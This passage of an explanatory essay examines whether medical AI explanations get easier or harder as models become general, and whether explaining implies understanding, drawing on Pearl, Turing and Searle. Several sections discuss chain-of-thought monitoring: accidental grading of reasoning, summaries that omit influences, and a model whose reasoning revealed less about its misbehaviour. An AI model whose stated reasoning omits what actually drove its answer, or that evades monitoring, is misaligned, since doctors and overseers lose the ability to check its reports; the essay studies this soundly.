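The damage isn't always large. OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded its models' written reasoning during training, but concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

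CheXNet can't develop this fault because it doesn't write any text that training could make more presentable. Its explanations can be wrong in other ways.

### Reasoning that the doctor can't read

Companies may show users only a summary of the written reasoning, or none of it. This matters because the visible answer can omit an influence that the full reasoning mentions, as Linzmayer and Elhadad found with planted statements. A doctor who sees only the summary can't tell whether the model never considered the swollen calf or the summary left it out.

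Some of the reasoning may not be written as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth. In such designs, a network passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it does more of its work without producing text that people can read.

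In OpenAI's tests, Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs, according to the system card quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. The tests didn't involve diagnosis, and the quoted passage doesn't attribute the difference to recurrent depth. But the result is direct evidence that a more capable model can be harder to monitor than the one before it.

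### Patterns that have no name

Even if a model reported everything that influenced its diagnosis, the explanation would need words for the patterns it had detected. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Judy Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) reported that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists can't do this. The researchers tested obvious explanations, such as body size and differences in disease, but these accounted for little of the result. The networks often succeeded even on badly degraded images. If the patterns they used also influenced a diagnosis, nobody would know how to describe them.

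Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more generally in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* that for some decisions of an advanced system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and understandable to people. An accurate explanation would be too much for a person to take in, and shortening it would leave out things that mattered.

Suppose a general model reads the 67-year-old's entire medical record and finds 400 small facts that each add 0.005 to the log odds of pneumonia. Together they add 2.0, enough to raise the probability from 50% to 88%. An explanation that listed five of these facts would cover just over 1% of the total, and removing any one fact would barely change the probability.

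Yampolskiy's argument applies to complete explanations, which doctors seldom need. A doctor can ask whether the model would still diagnose pneumonia without the shadow, and that question has a short, exact answer however large the model is. A diagnosis based on 400 small facts is harder to explain, and nobody knows how many diagnoses are like that. The best short answer would be that no particular fact decided it, which gives the doctor little to check.

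People can also learn some concepts they didn't have before. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal numbers for concepts missing from human games and kept those that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new puzzles.

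The grandmasters' learning is encouraging because they learned from examples and didn't need a name for each idea. Kim and colleagues did something similar in medicine when they linked hobnailing in lung tumours to a mutation. But Schut and colleagues had discarded the concepts that the other network couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. Grandmasters can also play out a position to see whether an idea works, while doctors might need years of follow-up to find out.

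Unfamiliar concepts are already a problem in narrow systems such as AlphaZero and Gichoya's networks. A general model might find more of them because it can combine images, laboratory results and notes, but it might also be better at describing them. Neither effect has been shown for diagnosis.

### Training a model to explain itself

The best support for the third view comes from experiments that train models to explain themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for odd behaviour in a language model and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's input names were causing the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts after the system changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

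The researchers then asked other AI models to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Some could use tools that read the target model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, but none of the three tools improved the predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but rarely showed that one caused the other. Changing the input and running the model again is still the most dependable way to find what causes a behaviour, in a general model as in an image classifier.

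Training on the results of these edits worked better. Models learned to predict more accurately how an edit would change their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on. Training them to explain a behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. Such explanations would be more useful to a doctor than predictions, because they could reveal a cause the doctor hadn't thought to ask about.

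*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that models often cannot explain their own computations until they are trained to. After training, a model did this more accurately than other models trained to explain the same computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) compares such efforts to MYCIN's explanations, except that MYCIN could print the rule it had run. Language models have no such rule, so developers have to test whether a model's explanation is right.

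The third view therefore fits the present evidence best. Greater capability has widened the range of questions a system can answer but hasn't reliably made its answers more faithful, while training specifically for faithfulness has had some success. Capability and explanation aren't fully separate, though. A model needs a certain level of ability before developers can train it to explain itself, and a model that can do more without writing out its steps gives them less text to check.

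### Comparing one generation with the next

To decide between the three views, a developer would have to put the same hidden set of patients to several generations of its models. It would also need pairs of models with equal diagnostic accuracy, only one of which had been trained to explain itself. The views predict different results:

| Measurement | Easier | Harder | Separate problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
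| Share of an observer's errors that explanations remove | Rises with each generation | Falls | Depends on training |
| Share of influences on the ranking that go unmentioned | Falls | Rises | Depends on training |
| Difference between equally accurate models with and without training in explanation | Small | Small | Large |

The observer should have to predict how medically important changes, such as a newly swollen calf, would affect the ranking. Researchers should count an unmentioned influence only if it changed the ranking. Otherwise, a new model unaffected by crude hints would seem more open than its predecessor only because it had fewer influences to disclose. They should score the full reasoning and the text shown to doctors separately, since a company can change one without changing the other.

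Developers should also record how often each model reaches the right diagnosis without writing any reasoning. If that share rises while explanations more often omit something that influenced the diagnosis, this would support the view that general AI makes explanation harder. But if equally accurate models differ more from each other on these measures than one generation differs from the next, a hospital would learn more about a model's explanations from how it was trained than from how general it is.

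## Is the ability to explain a step toward strong AI?

If training can teach a model to explain its diagnoses accurately, it is tempting to think that the model must understand them. The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can explain a conclusion without understanding it.
2. Understanding is what weak AI lacks.
3. So a system that explains its diagnoses has moved towards strong AI.

Whether explaining is a step toward strong AI depends largely on what "explain" means. Reporting why a system ranked pneumonia first may take only a record of the computation. MYCIN did this by printing the rules it had run, which required no understanding of what an infection is. A heatmap program can explain CheXNet without CheXNet doing any explaining. A link to strong AI is more plausible for justification, where a system gives medical reasons for favoring pneumonia over a clot and defends them when a doctor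 objects.

The term "strong AI" is just as ambiguous. *Consistency of Medical Data Using Intelligent Neuron Faster R-CNN Algorithm* (Kim and Huh, 2020) describes weak AI as solving a limited range of problems in ways that are hard to explain. If being hard to explain were alone enough to make AI weak, MYCIN would be stronger than any current language model. Strong AI in Searle's sense requires a mind, and it is much less clear that explaining a diagnosis brings a machine closer to having one.

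### An oral examination

The best-known argument for judging a machine by its answers is Alan Turing's (1950). Professor Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing imagined an examiner questioning such a machine about the line that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

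Examiners use this method to find out whether students understand a subject or have "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep giving such answers. Anyone who still demanded proof of inner feelings would have to demand it of other people too, and could never be sure that anyone else had a mind.

Senior doctors question trainees in much the same way. A trainee can memorise that fever, crackles and a shadow suggest pneumonia. It is harder to say what to suspect if the 67-year-old's shadow is still there after two months of antibiotics, but a trainee who knows what the antibiotics were supposed to do may suggest a tumour.

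Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, argued in 1986 that explanation is central to intelligence, because people need to know the causes of what they see before they can plan or predict well. Schank and Leake (1989) described how a program could explain an event by remembering an old explanation and adapting it. Their example system was named after Swale, a racehorse that died suddenly. It could adapt the explanation for a well-known runner's death while jogging, which was caused by a hidden heart defect. This is a little like diagnosis, and the program could apply an explanation to a case unlike the one it came from. But the system was narrow and had few explanations to adapt.

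The physicist David Deutsch sets a higher standard, the ability to create new explanations. He thinks this ability distinguishes people from existing programs, and that a program that had it would be a general intelligence. Repeating a textbook's explanation of pneumonia would not count, however fluent the answer. An AI's usual medical explanation is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence even when it is correct, because somebody else worked it out.

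### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, connects explanation to strong AI through cause and effect. Pearl sorts questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation:

- Association, *P*(*y* | *x*): how much does hearing crackles change the probability of pneumonia?
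- Intervention, *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*): will a patient like this recover if the doctor gives antibiotics? The "do" means that someone sets *x*, instead of just observing it.
- Counterfactuals, *P*(*yₓ* | *x*′, *y*′): this patient took antibiotics and recovered. Would they have recovered without them?

Information from a lower level can't by itself settle a question from a higher one. Suppose a hospital has 500 severe and 500 mild cases of pneumonia, and gives a strong antibiotic to 400 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones. These are the recovery rates:

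| | With the antibiotic | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe cases | 60% | 40% |
| Mild cases | 95% | 90% |
| All cases | 67% | 80% |

The antibiotic helps both groups, but treated patients do worse overall because most of them were severely ill. To predict what would happen if everyone got it, Pearl's method weights each group by its share of all patients, where *z* is severity:

*P*(recovery | do(antibiotic)) = Σ *P*(recovery | antibiotic, *z*) *P*(*z*) = 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.775

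Without the antibiotic, the same sum gives 0.65. The formula is right only if nothing except severity affects both who gets the antibiotic and who recovers. The records can't confirm this, so somebody has to assume it.

A causal method can also show that the data are insufficient. To estimate how pneumonia patients with asthma would fare under ordinary care, researchers need data on some who received it, and Caruana and colleagues had almost none. Pearl's method should then give no estimate, whereas their additive model lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma.

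Even a perfect experiment doesn't settle counterfactuals. In a randomised trial, half the patients might recover and half die, both in the group given a drug and in the group not given it. The drug may do nothing, in which case a patient who took it and recovered would have recovered anyway. But the trial would give the same figures if the drug saved everyone who would have died and killed everyone who would have recovered, and in that case the same patient would have died without it.

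Pearl puts "why" questions on the counterfactual level and argues that learning from data alone leaves a machine on the level of association. Pearl concludes that such machines can't be the basis for strong AI. But Pearl uses "strong AI" to mean human-level intelligence, so this is a claim about what machines can do, and it leaves open whether they have minds.

Holzinger and colleagues apply Pearl's claim to medicine. They also introduce the term "causability" for how well an explanation gives a human expert a specified level of causal understanding. Causability measures the doctor's understanding, so an explanation could score perfectly even if the machine that produced it understood nothing.

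Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, wrote that a truly intelligent system must understand context, which they considered a far-off goal. Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2021), in *The augmented radiologist*, observed that trained models could measure how similar two cases were but couldn't explain why. This is truer of a prototype network, which compares lists of numbers, than of a current language model, which readily generates reasons.

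It is not settled whether those reasons come from causal reasoning. The review *Critique of impure reason* describes the causal abilities of language models as debated, although it reports that GPT-4 could infer the direction of cause and effect well enough to diagnose neuropathic pain. Pearl's limits apply to what a machine can work out from passive observation. A language model's training text also includes the results of trials and the explanations people drew from them, so the model can give a correct answer at any of Pearl's levels without having derived it.

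A model's output is easier to explain than a patient's illness, because people can rerun the model with one thing changed. Anyone with access to CheXNet can remove the shadow from an X-ray and run the model again, but a doctor can't repeat the 67-year-old's pneumonia without the antibiotics. People can therefore give an exact causal account of a network's output even if the network doesn't represent cause and effect.

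### Removing the disease

Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, built Pearl's kind of question into a diagnostic program. Most programs rank diseases by how probable they are given the findings. Richens and colleagues argue that a diagnosis should identify the disease causing the symptoms, which may not be the most probable one. In their example, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lasting form of lung damage, is common in such patients but unlikely to have caused these symptoms, so a good doctor would think of angina.

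Their program asks how many of the patient's symptoms would disappear if someone cured the disease. They call the answer the expected disablement:

𝔼(*D*, *E*) = Σ |*S*₊ \ *S*′₊| × *P*(*S*′ | *E*, do(*D* = absent))

Here *D* is the disease, *E* is everything known about the patient and *S*₊ is the set of symptoms the patient has. The sum runs over every combination of symptoms *S*′ that might remain after the cure. For each one, |*S*₊ \ *S*′₊| is the number of symptoms that have gone.

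Suppose an old scan shows that the 67-year-old has mild emphysema, and that the probability of pneumonia is 20% before the doctor considers two symptoms, a cough and breathlessness. Pneumonia triggers each symptom with a probability of 0.75, and mild emphysema does so with a probability of 0.2. The triggers work independently, and one is enough. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. With both diseases, a symptom is missing only if both triggers fail, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. So each symptom appears with a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for emphysema alone.
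2. The patient has both symptoms. By Bayes' rule, the probability of pneumonia is (0.2 × 0.8²) / (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.128 / 0.16 = 0.8.
3. Curing pneumonia removes a symptom if pneumonia triggered it and emphysema didn't. Among patients with both diseases and the symptom, that share is (0.75 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.75. Multiplying by the 0.8 probability of pneumonia gives 0.6 per symptom, or 1.2 symptoms in total.
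4. Curing emphysema removes a symptom if only emphysema triggered it. The share is (0.2 × 0.25) / 0.8 = 0.0625 if the patient also has pneumonia, and 1 if not. That gives 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25 per symptom, or 0.5 in total.

Ranking by probability puts emphysema first, at 100%, and pneumonia second, at 80%. Ranking by expected disablement puts pneumonia first, which is more useful to a doctor deciding what to treat tonight.

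Richens and colleagues also tried a measure called expected sufficiency, which counts the symptoms that would remain if someone removed every other cause. In this example it gives 1.5 for pneumonia and 0.8 for emphysema. The two measures performed almost identically in their tests.

They used 1,671 written cases prepared by a panel of doctors. Another 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of them, listing as many diseases as they liked, and the programs had to return lists of the same length. The doctors' lists included the right disease 71.4% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the program that ranked diseases by probability and 77.3% for the one that ranked them by expected sufficiency. The latter did at least as well as 33 of the 44 doctors on the cases those doctors had seen.

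Both rankings used the same model of diseases and symptoms, so the improvement came entirely from the change in ranking method. The counterfactual ranking placed the right disease higher in 24.7% of cases and lower in 1.9%. It had only a small advantage when the program could name just one disease. With lists of more than five diseases, it cut the number of missed diagnoses by about 30%.

The cases were simulated, and the people who wrote them had matched the symptoms to those in the model where possible, which probably helped the programs. But the doctors could read extra notes that the programs couldn't. All three researchers worked for Babylon Health. The article listed the company among their affiliations but declared no competing interests. *Author Correction* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2021) later corrected this error.

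This is the best evidence here that a better kind of explanation can also mean better diagnosis. But the program is narrow, and people supplied its causal knowledge, with doctors and epidemiologists setting the probabilities. In the model, a disease can cause a symptom but never prevent one, although in a real patient a disease that weakens the immune system may prevent a fever. Assumptions of this kind let the program answer counterfactual questions that data alone would leave open. The program therefore reaches Pearl's highest level for one kind of question, using a model that people built and that it can't revise.

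### The Chinese room

*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) rejects the hope that mastering causal reasoning would produce strong AI. The classic argument that no program can produce a mind is in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980).

Searle imagines being locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and questions about it. He follows the rules, matching symbols by their shapes, and passes back answers that look like a native speaker's, without understanding a word. A computer running the same rules would have nothing he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

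The direct target of Searle's Chinese Room argument was Schank's work. Schank's programs could take a story about a man who stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burned, and answer that he hadn't eaten it, although this wasn't stated in the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* traces Searle's case to the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax (the rules for handling symbols) is not enough for semantics (their meaning).

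The story in Searle's thought experiment could be the 67-year-old's chart, and the questions could come from a senior doctor. Searle would answer them correctly and still not know that the patient had a cough. He also denies that the computer understands a little, as a person might understand French less well than English, and says its understanding is "zero". If he is right, a system that explains its diagnoses better is no closer to strong AI.

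Searle answered several replies:

- The systems reply is that the person is only one part, and that the whole system, with its rulebook and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do everything in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand.
- According to the robot reply, the program would understand if it controlled a body with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that the camera's signals would reach the person in the room as more meaningless symbols.
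- The brain simulator reply proposes a program that copies every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the person copying the signals with water pipes and valves, and finds no understanding in the person or the pipes.
- The other minds reply is close to Turing's point that people also judge each other by behaviour. Searle answers that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

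The systems reply seems the strongest, because Searle's answer assumes that the person doing the memorising would know if anything understood Chinese, and defenders of the reply deny that. The scale of modern models also makes the thought experiment hard to trust. A small language model with 14 billion weights needs roughly 28 billion multiplications and additions for each piece of a word. At one per second, the person in the room would need nearly 900 years to produce one piece. Searle could fairly answer that speed is irrelevant to meaning, but few people have reliable intuitions about a process like that.

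Searle accepts that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be reasonable to credit it with a mind until we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. So the more completely people can explain a system as a program, the less reason Searle would have to think that it understands anything. MYCIN's printed rules, for example, would give him a reason to doubt that it understands medicine.

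Searle accepts that machines can think, since brains are machines, and other materials might have the same powers. He claims only that running the right program is never enough. If his argument works, good answers don't guarantee understanding, but they could still be evidence of it. A hospital doesn't have to settle whether the room understands, because its answers are, by design, as good as a native speaker's.

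### Four meanings of a step

A step towards strong AI could mean wider competence, causal reasoning, accurate self-report or real understanding. Existing systems combine these in different ways:

| System | Wider competence | Causal reasoning | Accurate self-report | Real understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | No | Little | Yes, for the rules it ran | No sign of it |
| Concept bottleneck for images | No | No | Partly, for the final step | No sign of it |
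| Counterfactual diagnosis | No | Yes, in a model people wrote | Yes, for its ranking | No sign of it |
| Current language models | Yes | Disputed | Unreliable | Disputed |

Neither faithful explanation nor generality guarantees the other. MYCIN and the counterfactual program explain their results faithfully but are not general. Language models are far more general, but their explanations often omit a planted hint that changed the answer.

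Accurate self-report isn't a good sign of a mind either. The shoppers who chose stockings by their position were wrong about their reasons despite having minds, while MYCIN reported its rules correctly and presumably had no mind. The experiments in which Claude sometimes detected a concept that researchers had injected are more interesting, but they concern access to internal states, which a system could have without understanding medicine.

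The last column depends heavily on definitions. Searle quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. On that view, MYCIN had beliefs too, and strong AI has existed for a long time. Searle objects that a theory of mind has to distinguish minds from thermostats.

Causal reasoning is probably the most valuable of the four for patients. It improved diagnoses in the study by Richens and colleagues, and Pearl argues that it also helps a system adapt when conditions change. For example, a doctor at a new hospital may need to replace only the prior in the Bayes calculation.

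### Questions that nobody prepared for

The link between explaining and understanding is most convincing when an examiner can ask anything about an unfamiliar case. With 20 findings that may each be present or absent, there are more than a million possible patients. For each patient, the examiner could ask whether reversing each of the 20 findings would change the diagnosis, which makes about 21 million questions. No textbook lists the answers, so a system that kept getting them right would need something more compact to work from, such as knowledge of how diseases produce findings.

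Examiners could make memorising even less useful by inventing a disease. For example, they could describe an infection that blocks small vessels in the lungs and prevents fever, then ask how it would appear in the 67-year-old, how to tell it from an ordinary clot, and what would improve if a drug opened the vessels but did not treat the infection. The answers follow from the description, though no training text contains them. The examiners should base later questions on earlier answers, as Turing's examiner did. They should also change the chart and run the system again to check whether its ranking changes as it predicted.

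A system that only repeated familiar text would fail quickly, like the small model that kept writing about acute mountain sickness when the question said "chronic". A system that passed would have shown wide competence and causal reasoning, and the reruns would measure how well it could predict its own behaviour. Turing, unlike Searle, would probably have accepted that as understanding.

Deutsch's standard would require the system to produce an explanation that nobody had given it. The link between hobnailing and a mutation in lung tumours doesn't meet it, because an association doesn't explain why the two occur together. If a system proposed a mechanism and correctly predicted the result of an experiment that no one had done yet, it would be hard to argue that it was only repeating what people had written.
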